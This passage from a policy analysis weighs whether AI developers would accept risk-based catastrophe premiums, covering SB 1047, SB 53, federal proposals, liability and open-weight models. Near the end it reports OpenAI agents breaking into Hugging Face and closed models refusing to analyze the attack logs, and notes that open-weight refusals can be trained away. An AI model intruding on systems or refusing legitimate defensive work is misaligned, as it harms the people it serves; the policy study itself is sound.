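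Anthropic thought detailed government rules might make more sense once the industry had established good practices, perhaps in as little as two to three years. That would be between August 2026 and August 2027, so its 2024 objections may no longer reflect its views.

### Opponents with similar safety frameworks, and a newcomer in favor

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 on the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security and competition with China. He also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. OpenAI instead supported several federal bills, including one to give the new AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress.

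Wiener replied that the letter didn't criticize a single provision of the bill, according to a copy of the press release on Longterm Wiki. This was a slight exaggeration, since Kwon had objected to giving state agencies responsibility for risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But Kwon didn't argue that OpenAI couldn't afford to comply.

Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta also opposed the bill, partly because it released open-weight models. The Markup included Microsoft among the companies that had sent lawmakers long letters, but Microsoft told KQED that it had taken no position and would prefer a federal law.

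OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, which Anthropic described as broadly similar to what the bill required. Wiener told KQED that the bill only made companies run safety tests they had already promised. If a company's existing practices determined its position, OpenAI and Google should have been about as supportive as Anthropic.

They may have objected to the legal consequences more than to the work. A company can weaken a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, as several later did, but it can be sued for breaking a legal duty. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told The Markup that liability was "alien to tech." A developer that already takes precautions might still oppose a premium because it would make those precautions an obligation.

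Elon Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to explain with a simple theory in which leaders back regulation and newcomers fight it. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, reported that Musk wanted California to pass the bill. Musk called the decision "a tough call" but claimed to have advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. His company xAI was a newcomer, founded only the year before, and it wasn't among the companies whose safety frameworks Anthropic had listed.

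The bill would probably have covered xAI's future models, since the company had just opened a huge computing center in Memphis. But complying might have cost little compared with building the center, and the expense could have discouraged poorer newcomers from following. Musk was also suing OpenAI, so commercial rivalry may have played a part. Posting in favor of a bill is much cheaper than paying a premium every year. Musk's support shows that a late entrant won't always oppose safety rules, but it doesn't show what xAI would do if a government rated it as high-risk.

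### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Wiener responded that companies building extremely powerful technology still faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers, according to Fortune (2024).

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), includes Governor Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047. Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether people were using a model for something risky. These objections would apply to a premium scaled to computing power. They would apply less to a premium based on an accurate measure of risk, and Newsom did want "severe consequences for bad actors."

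Newsom then asked a group of experts for recommendations. In their June 2025 report, they called for more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Wiener expanded SB 53 to include these measures.

SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but dropped the $100 million threshold for training cost. Its main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

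Frontier developers with less revenue have to publish only basic information about their models, such as intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

Lawmakers weakened the bill to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covered. The state's technology department can only recommend that the legislature make such changes.

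The maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. For a company that has just passed the $500 million threshold, it is 0.2% of yearly revenue. Being caught breaking the law could still hurt a developer's reputation, but the fine is tiny compared with the premiums in the earlier examples. SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

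Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law tests whether developers accept a duty to disclose their safety practices, but not whether they would accept a large charge that depended on how good those practices were.

The state could use the information it collects to rate developers, but outsiders couldn't rate them from the state's annual incident reports, which combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

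### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

SB 53 matches most of the requests that Anthropic had made a year earlier.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No new safety regulator | Dropped the Frontier Model Division but kept a supervisory board | No new regulator; an existing emergency agency receives reports |
| Limited enforcement before harm | Partly; the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene | Fines for failing to publish, report or follow one's own framework |
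| 15 days to report incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| No whistleblower protections for contractors | Covered contractors | Covers only certain employees |
| No customer checks by cloud computing companies | Required the checks | No such requirement |
| Framework quality counts in liability | Yes | No |

SB 53 meets every request in the table except the one that would have hurt careless rivals most. We can't tell from this how much Anthropic influenced the bill, because its opponents wanted some of the same changes. But Anthropic was more enthusiastic about SB 53 than about SB 1047, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if its support had depended on making careless rivals pay more after a disaster.

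Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the latest round of amendments. The bill would legally require what Anthropic and many of its competitors already did. Anthropic argued that without the bill, companies might cut back on safety and disclosure "in order to compete," and that the law would create "a level playing field."

A company that already spends more on safety than its rivals can gain financially from a law that makes them spend as much. Suppose a careful developer spends $18 million a year on testing and disclosure while its rival spends nothing. A law then requires both to do work that costs $20 million a year. The careful developer's costs rise by $2 million and its rival's by $20 million. Both now spend the same amount, so the law removes the careful developer's cost disadvantage without giving it an advantage.

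A risk-based premium could give the careful developer lower costs than its rival for as long as the rival remained riskier. Support for a level playing field therefore doesn't imply support for such a premium. Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, had also used a version of the phrase "level playing field" when Wiener added the transparency rules, and Wiener's office repeated it after the bill passed, so the phrase wasn't Anthropic's own.

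Anthropic did ask for SB 53 to be stricter. It wanted developers to disclose more about their tests and safeguards, and it thought regulators should be able to update the rules. It also worried that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models. In 2024, it had asked for the state to be able to raise the threshold in SB 1047 so that the law would cover fewer models.

One reason for the change may be that disclosure was less risky for Anthropic than having the state judge its precautions. Anthropic already published detailed reports on its models, so it knew roughly what more disclosure would cost. Textile mills similarly accepted dust limits once they had bought the machines to meet them. Alternatively, Anthropic may have become more concerned about the models themselves.

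### Trade groups and quiet developers

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. These three groups argued in a joint letter that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size." They wrote that small companies could also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. They quoted Newsom's expert group, which had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size.

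If we take their requests literally, these groups wanted broader and more risk-based coverage than the bill's supporters did. But they also wanted lower penalties, narrower whistleblower protections and at least 60 days for companies to fix violations. They may have been trying to spread the burden to smaller competitors, or to give lawmakers a principled reason to delay. A group that calls for a "risk-based framework" wouldn't necessarily support a charge that rises with risk.

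In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53. It didn't list OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI as supporters or opponents. These companies may have been indifferent or preferred to let trade groups speak for them. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

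After Newsom signed SB 53, Meta called it "a positive step" toward balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Meta had nothing to gain by opposing the law by then, so the statement is better evidence that Meta could accept the law than that it had wanted one.

| Developer | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Stated reasons | Existing practice |
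|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wanted changes, then cautiously favorable | Endorsed it | Safety too new for strict standards (2024); level playing field (2025) | Published the industry's first safety framework |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No position listed | Wanted federal rules (2024) | Had a framework by 2024 |
| Google | Opposed | No position listed | Harm to AI development in California (2024) | Had a framework by 2024 |
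| Microsoft | Told KQED it had no position | No position listed | Preferred federal law (2024) | Had a similar approach by 2025, according to Anthropic |
| Meta | Opposed | No position listed; praised it after signature | Harm to innovation and open models (2024); balanced regulation (2025) | Had made voluntary safety commitments |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No position listed | Risk to the public (2024) | Not among the companies with frameworks that Anthropic listed in 2024 |

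### Did support follow the cost of complying?

The developers' positions on SB 1047 don't closely match their existing practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had safety frameworks, but only Anthropic came to favor the bill. Musk supported it even though xAI probably had more work to do.

The overall burden of each bill better explains how developers responded. SB 53 required much less than SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it and Meta praised it. This is weak evidence, because it covers only six companies and two bills, and much else had changed in a year. But it suggests that developers may care more about how much a law burdens them than about whether it burdens their rivals more. If so, a risk-based premium of hundreds of millions of dollars could face opposition even from developers that would pay less than their competitors.

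A developer trying to burden its rivals should also want few exemptions, as in the earlier example with five developers. Yet Anthropic approved of exempting smaller companies from both bills. This is evidence against the simple theory, but not very strong, because most of the exempt startups weren't serious competitors and exempting them made the bills easier to pass.

The thresholds treat late entrants differently from small startups. SB 1047 would have covered a well-funded newcomer like xAI as soon as it trained a large enough model. Under SB 53, a newcomer that trains an equally large model has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. If a public backstop used the same revenue threshold, a newcomer could pay nothing in its early years, however dangerous its models were. Neither bill would cover a developer that trained a powerful model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

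### When careful developers have more to lose

Most of the duties in the two bills were the same for every developer above the threshold, though complying could still cost more for less careful companies because they had more to change. SB 1047's test of reasonable care, however, was a risk-differentiated obligation, because two developers that caused the same disaster could have faced different liability depending on the quality of their precautions.

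SB 53 could put more legal pressure on a careful developer than on a less careful one. It fines large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks, but it sets no minimum standard for those frameworks. Suppose one company promises 50 specific safety measures and another promises five vague ones. If each company has a 2% chance each year of breaking any given promise, the first will break an average of one promise a year and the second will break one every ten years. The more ambitious company could face ten times as many fines, even if its models were much safer.

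The fines are too small to matter much by themselves, but a premium based on the same measure would give developers a strong reason to promise less. Anthropic had warned in August 2024 that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. Anthropic also wanted stronger incentives, but SB 53 became law without them.

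## Testing, liability and insurance in the federal debate of 2026

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer thought disclosure laws such as SB 53 were enough. It wanted Congress to require outside tests of powerful AI models and to let the government keep dangerous ones off the market. A developer that failed such a test could lose far more than it would from SB 53's fines. But Anthropic hadn't proposed a charge that rises with risk.

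### Anthropic's June proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he had moved from favoring disclosure to favoring required testing. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the real dangers, and disclosure was a way to gather evidence first. Then Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, and Amodei called for rules like those for airplanes, which have to pass technical tests. He wrote that Anthropic would put "substantial financial backing" behind its proposals, which is a bigger commitment than an endorsement letter.

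Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A newcomer with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year on research and trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would have every duty under the proposal. It would have none under SB 53, which starts at 10²⁶ calculations. A company that earned $200 million and spent $600 million on research would have no duties under the proposal, however large its models.

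Covered developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Every six months they would publish a report on the risk remaining after their safeguards, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of that report. A government could use these reports to set risk-based premiums.

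The proposal would fine developers that skip tests or fail to report incidents. The fines would grow with a developer's worldwide revenue, but the proposal gives no percentage. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 1% of its yearly revenue would be about $670 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The fines would depend on a company's size and its record of violations, and only indirectly on how dangerous its models were.

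Under the proposal, lawmakers could let an agency fine a developer for releasing a model with "inadequately mitigated risks," bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first.

A fine for inadequately mitigated risks is the closest thing in the proposal to a risk-based premium, but a careful developer would much prefer the fine. The two developers described earlier, with 0.1% and 0.5% yearly chances of causing a $100 billion loss, would pay accurate premiums of $100 million and $500 million. If the government instead tolerated any risk up to 0.3% and charged developers above that level a fine of $400 million a year, the careless developer would still pay $400 million more than the careful one, but the careful one would pay nothing. We therefore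 can't infer from Anthropic's openness to such fines that it would accept a premium.

The framework doesn't mention insurance against AI disasters. It suggests that a common industry fund could pay the evaluators, but doesn't specify how much each developer should contribute. In the essay, Amodei accepted that taxes on "relevant companies" might finance income support if AI destroyed many jobs permanently, but he didn't tie the tax to how dangerous a company's models are.

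Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the proposals as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting to lock in its dominance. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest AI bills in state legislatures had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A large premium would be less likely to pass than those modest bills were.

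OpenAI also went beyond disclosure in June, with its own blueprint for federal law that included tests for severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate," according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The gate would presumably stop federal agencies from buying models that didn't meet the requirements, so a less careful developer could lose government contracts. The institute objected that these requirements relied on methods that didn't exist yet, many of which a risk-based premium would also need.

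### The draft bill that leaked in October

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control.

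| | June proposal | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Possible licensing, government ratings and random assignment | Certify themselves |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Include a significant risk of catastrophe that remains after safeguards | An imminent risk above the thresholds for casualties or damage |
| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal court |
| State laws on frontier AI safety | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strong as the proposal | Congress overrides them |
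| Lawsuits for damages | Complying with federal rules gives no immunity | State common law on liability remains |

The main bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the draft would have had outside organizations audit developers twice a year and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to prosecutors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws.

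Safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft was weaker, and Hashim (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under the draft, a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how doing so might hurt the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin was "viscerally angry" about the bill. The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it didn't let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for safe models. Hashim did find the draft's security rules better than the FRONTIER Act's.

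Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits." Anthropic had warned of the same problem in its June proposal, calling it "evaluator shopping."

Anthropic soon promised changes, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the company had turned the June ideas into legislative language for a few offices and would clarify that states kept an important role. He defended making the government persuade a court before blocking a model, but agreed that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used." Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic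 Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government needed to be able to block a model first and argue about it afterward, because some AI disasters can't be undone.

In December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he hadn't read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said his staff had gone beyond their task by writing a complete document and had made its override of state laws too broad, but that Anthropic's position on regulation hadn't changed. If so, the June proposal is a better guide than the October draft to what the company's leaders want, though the draft shows what its lobbyists were willing to offer Congress.

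### Why limit the power to block rivals?

The draft's limits on blocking are hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors. In the earlier example, two developers each earn $1,111, and if the government blocked one, the other would earn $2,500. So a developer would gain $1,389 if its rival were blocked and lose $1,111 if it were blocked itself. A developer that cared only about profit should want blocking to be easy unless it expected to be blocked more than 1.25 times as often as its rival. The real stakes would usually be smaller, because a blocked developer could keep selling its older models.

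Anthropic may have expected to be the target. In June, the US government had barred foreign access to Anthropic's best models, a step that Eastland, Green and Cook (2026) called extraordinary in *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley*. Hashim concluded that the draft came from a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government.

The same worry could lead a developer that leads on safety to oppose risk-based premiums, because the agency setting them could punish a company with a bad rating. In its June proposal, Anthropic tried to limit this danger by requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Risk-based premiums would need a similar rule that still let developers with equally capable models pay different amounts if their safeguards differed.

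Anthropic became more willing to let governments act before a disaster. In 2024, it asked California lawmakers to bar the state from suing over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in late October 2026, the company told Governor Newsom that officials should be able to seek court orders to block risky models. It said this about two weeks after the leak, so the criticism may have influenced its position. The position also fits the June proposal, which would leave states free to regulate unless there was a strong federal law.

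### Amodei's November principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for federal legislation:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded inside AI companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- slower progress at the frontier

None of the five is about liability or insurance. The last two would limit how fast developers could move. Developers might accept such limits more readily than a charge, as polluting companies did.

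The embedded evaluators could still make a premium easier to set. With access like an employee's, they would see how a company treats its safeguards day to day, which a reviewer can't learn from published reports. Anthropic had already voluntarily begun working with some of these evaluators. But if a government later used their findings to set premiums, companies might give them less access.

### Antitrust relief and immunity from damages

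In September, developers and federal officials sometimes meant different things when they argued about "liability". Antitrust law bars certain agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices. An antitrust exemption would let a company make agreements that the law otherwise forbids, but people hurt by its AI could still sue it. Immunity from damages would stop those people from recovering their losses from the company.

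In an essay published on September 12, Amodei called for leading developers to slow down together and asked the government for antitrust relief through "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay and President Trump rejected it. But OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't currently think a waiver was necessary. It had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

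| Request | Who made or supported it | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust carve-outs and legal safe harbors for sharing threat information | Anthropic, in its June proposal | Sharing information with competitors and the government |
| A narrow antitrust waiver | Amodei, in September | Safety talks between competitors |
| A broad antitrust exemption | AI companies, according to Law360 | A coordinated slowdown |
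| Immunity for "critical harms" | OpenAI, which supported an Illinois bill | Developers, from claims for damages |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the government should be wary of liability exemptions. He said "the best way to guarantee safety" was for AI's creators to be liable for what they build. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the antitrust request.

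A week later, Bessent accused the labs of warning that they might destroy the world while asking the government for a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He said they had tried this "last week," so he probably meant the debate over Amodei's essay. If he was referring to immunity from damages, he was mistaken about what Amodei had requested. An antitrust waiver does shield companies from one kind of liability, which may explain the confusion.

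In October, the Trump administration called the AI industry's request for an exemption "moat-digging," or building protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This is broader than the waiver in Amodei's essay, and it's hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view in September that it didn't need one.

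Competitors can profit from an agreement among themselves without any charge on their rivals. In the two-developer example, each company sells 33.3 units and earns $1,111. If they agreed to sell 25 units each, the price would rise from $53.33 to $70, and each would earn $1,250 and pay the government nothing. Slowing research isn't the same as agreeing to sell less, and there may be sound safety reasons for a slowdown. But officials have grounds to ask what else an antitrust exemption would permit, and wanting one doesn't show that a developer is willing to pay for its risks.

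### Illinois and limits on developers' liability

OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444. As Wright describes it, the bill would shield AI developers from liability for "critical harms" from their models, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people.

Immunity would save a developer as much in damages as free insurance would, but victims would bear the losses instead of taxpayers. If the developers described earlier could pay all their damages, full immunity would save the careful one an average of $100 million a year and the careless one $500 million. Both would gain, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that it expected a bad safety rating. It does suggest OpenAI might be reluctant to pay for cover against the same harms, since it would have no damages to insure if nobody could sue it.

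Anthropic took a different view of immunity in its June proposal, writing that following federal rules shouldn't give a developer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. Cimino said in October that the leaked draft preserved state common law on liability. The two companies disagree on the general question, but these statements aren't evidence that Anthropic lobbied against SB 3444, which its proposal doesn't mention.

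Keeping liability would also fit a strategy of raising rivals' costs if courts treated careless developers more harshly. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were considering in September a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. A duty of care would make a developer's liability depend on its precautions, as SB 1047 would have done. Unlike an insurance premium, it would cost the developer nothing until someone sued.

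### Which developers want cover, and at what price?

Anthropic has the clearest reason to want a public backstop. Sellers reported that the company warned investors in its prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, and disclosed that it had made uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit. The cost of insuring its directors and officers was also rising. But neither the June proposal nor the five November principles called for public cover. OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it wants to avoid paying damages. A backstop could also achieve that, but the company would presumably prefer immunity to paying a premium.

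Developers would value insurance more if courts held them responsible for damage. Bessent and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred existing liability law to new safety rules, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found that few precedents settled whether a developer or its customer should pay for damage by a rogue AI agent. If courts usually blamed the customer, a developer would have little reason to buy insurance, though a few large verdicts against developers could change that quickly.

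The administration is also unlikely to give developers a free backstop. Bessent said the government couldn't absolve the labs and announce that it was "going to take responsibility". That objection has less force if developers pay for the backstop and bear the first losses themselves, so a developer that wanted one might offer to pay.

The safer developer in the earlier example would then have to choose between paying for cover and having none. If the cover saved each company $3 a unit in expected legal costs and the rival's premium were $14, the safer developer would gain from the scheme as long as its own premium was below $8.50. If the cover were worth nothing, that limit would be $7. A developer that needed insurance could therefore support risk-based pricing at rates it would otherwise oppose.

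No developer is known to have asked for a premium based on risk. Anthropic has accepted mandatory testing, large fines and continued liability, and OpenAI has proposed audits and a procurement gate. Both would accept some costs that fall harder on less careful companies. The proposals for priced catastrophe cover, such as the mutual that Dattani helped design, have come from researchers and insurers, some of whom could profit from it.

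## Why open-weight developers and late entrants would probably object

Companies that publish their models' trained parameters, or *weights*, could face especially high risk-based premiums. So could late entrants, because an assessor would know little about them. Neither group seems to have commented publicly on such a premium, so their likely positions are inferred from what it would cost them and what they have said about other AI rules.

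### How publishing the weights changes the risk

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse a model that runs only on its developer's servers, and the developer's safeguards stop 99% of them. If each of the remaining ten has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the yearly chance of a disaster is about 0.1%, and an accurate premium is $100 million a year.

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its ways to stop misuse. It can't see what people do with their own copies. Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple desktop computers in someone's home, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The download also doesn't include the filters that a developer runs on its servers. The model will still refuse some dangerous requests, but those refusals come from the weights, which a skilled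 user can change by training the model on examples of compliance. If the safeguards now stop only 90% of attempts, ten times as many get through, and the accurate premium rises to $1 billion.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason and reported strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. It also recommends adding further guardrails in the model's documentation, quoted by Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. An honest business may add them but an attacker won't, so an assessor would need to test how well the model's safeguards survive a deliberate attempt to remove them.

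A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw can't recall a model once its weights are published. By the time the AI Alliance published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 over a million times and uploaded more than 600 altered versions. Supporters of open weights, including Meta and Microsoft, accept this point in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which says altered versions "are difficult to trace or reverse."

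The government would find it hard to decide how long an open-weight developer should pay. A company might sell access to a model for two years, but other people could use published copies for ten. A single charge at release would have to cover all ten years. Under an annual charge, the developer would still owe money for a model it had long since abandoned, and might go bankrupt before the bills stopped.

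An open-weight developer may also earn nothing from most of the use it pays for. If the premium comes to $1 per unit of use, a closed developer can add some of it to its price. An open-weight developer whose users run 500 million units on free copies would owe $500 million but have no price to raise. Meta isn't quite in this position, because Muse Spark Open's license requires some large companies to make a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert says this applies to companies that deploy the model and make more than $20 million a month across their whole business. But he expects many users to ignore the license, and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

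### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Open-weight developers could reply that they should pay only for the risk they add. Suppose attackers would otherwise use an existing open model, with a 0.9% yearly chance of the $100 billion disaster, and the new model raises that chance to 1%. The added risk has an expected cost of $100 million a year, the same as if the developer had kept the weights private. The developer's bill could be $100 million or $1 billion, depending on what the government compares its model with.

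Meta would have a good case under this rule. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out in July and August 2026. Someone planning an attack in October already had at least two stronger models to choose from. But Lambert finds that Western open-weight models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. Attackers may not care where a model comes from, but any user can have an accident, so a popular model could add more accidental harm than deliberate harm.

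Charging each developer only for the risk its model adds could leave most of the expected losses uncovered. Suppose five developers have each published a similar model, and together the models create a 1% yearly chance of the disaster. Removing one would lower the chance by only 0.02 percentage points, because attackers would switch to the other four. Each developer would therefore owe $20 million, and the government would collect $100 million against expected losses of $1 billion. Splitting the $1 billion equally would cover the losses, but each developer would then owe $200 million, ten times the expected harm it could prevent by withdrawing its model.

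Open models can also help people defend themselves against cyberattacks. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, closed commercial models refused to analyze the attack logs because of security concerns. Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The attacking models were also closed, so keeping their weights private had not prevented the break-in.

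This is evidence for openness, but closed developers could fix part of the problem by giving verified defenders better access. OpenAI could still change or withdraw the models that carried out the attack. Dario Amodei's main objection to powerful open-weight models is that nobody can do that once they are public.

If we count only the harm a model adds, we should also count only the benefits it adds. Hugging Face's defenders and everyone else already had access to stronger open models before Muse Spark Open. Its main added benefit for defense might be to organizations that can't or won't use Chinese models.

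Defense also works better against some dangers than others. A company can sometimes patch its software within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledges in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that few precedents exist for judging how likely biological misuse is. He would concentrate on controlling dangerous materials and approving new treatments faster.

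Openness has scientific benefits too. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face says in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) that public organizations and groups of researchers train models that are indispensable for understanding the technology. An insurance premium isn't a good way to reward these benefits, because it is supposed to cover expected losses. A government that values open research could pay for it separately.

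### What the critics said about SB 1047

In 2024, open-weight developers and their allies made similar arguments about liability. Meta's Rob Sherman told Senator Wiener that SB 1047 placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required developers to meet standards that didn't exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Markup reported that Meta also argued companies would publish fewer models if they could be held responsible for everything people did with them.

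In a letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren pointed out that Meta had already decided not to release advanced models in Europe. A high premium on published weights could lead Meta to withhold models in the United States too. A government that thought publication too dangerous would intend that result.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI in asking for changes to SB 1047. They supported the goal of responsible AI development but worried that the bill could harm the open-source community (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face, 2024). In its own *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla argued that the bill would concentrate AI in a few large companies and make it "less safe — not more."

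The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders also opposed the bill in a letter. They didn't think developers should be liable for other people's misuse, and they expected the computing threshold to become arbitrary as models changed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter's supporters thought the bill could "undermine competition," according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

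The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the most direct accusation of raising rivals' costs. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, said in an a16z interview that SB 1047 was a "regressive tax on AI innovation." He expected large companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to shape the definitions while small companies and academics lost out. He wanted the government to regulate dangerous applications and malicious users instead. In its letter to Wiener, a16z called the bill's obstacles "unnecessary and arbitrary."

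These objections are puzzling at first, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most of the startups the investors spoke for would have had no duties under it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* argues that the bill targeted Big Tech rather than startups, and that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it.

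But investors care about the few startups that grow very large. Suppose a fund owns 10% of each of 100 AI startups, and one of them becomes a frontier developer worth $20 billion. If a premium reduced that company's value by 10%, the fund would lose $200 million, even if its other 99 companies paid nothing. According to Transformer, a16z and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI. They might gain from a charge that fell mostly on OpenAI's competitors, which makes their positions harder to predict than those of companies with a single product.

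Wiener tried to accommodate open-weight developers. He clarified that they would have to shut down only the copies in their possession, and that they wouldn't be responsible for a model once someone had changed it enough to make it effectively a different one. A critic still thought the bill could slow or stop the release of open models, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that open-source developers might find the requirements "impossible to comply with."

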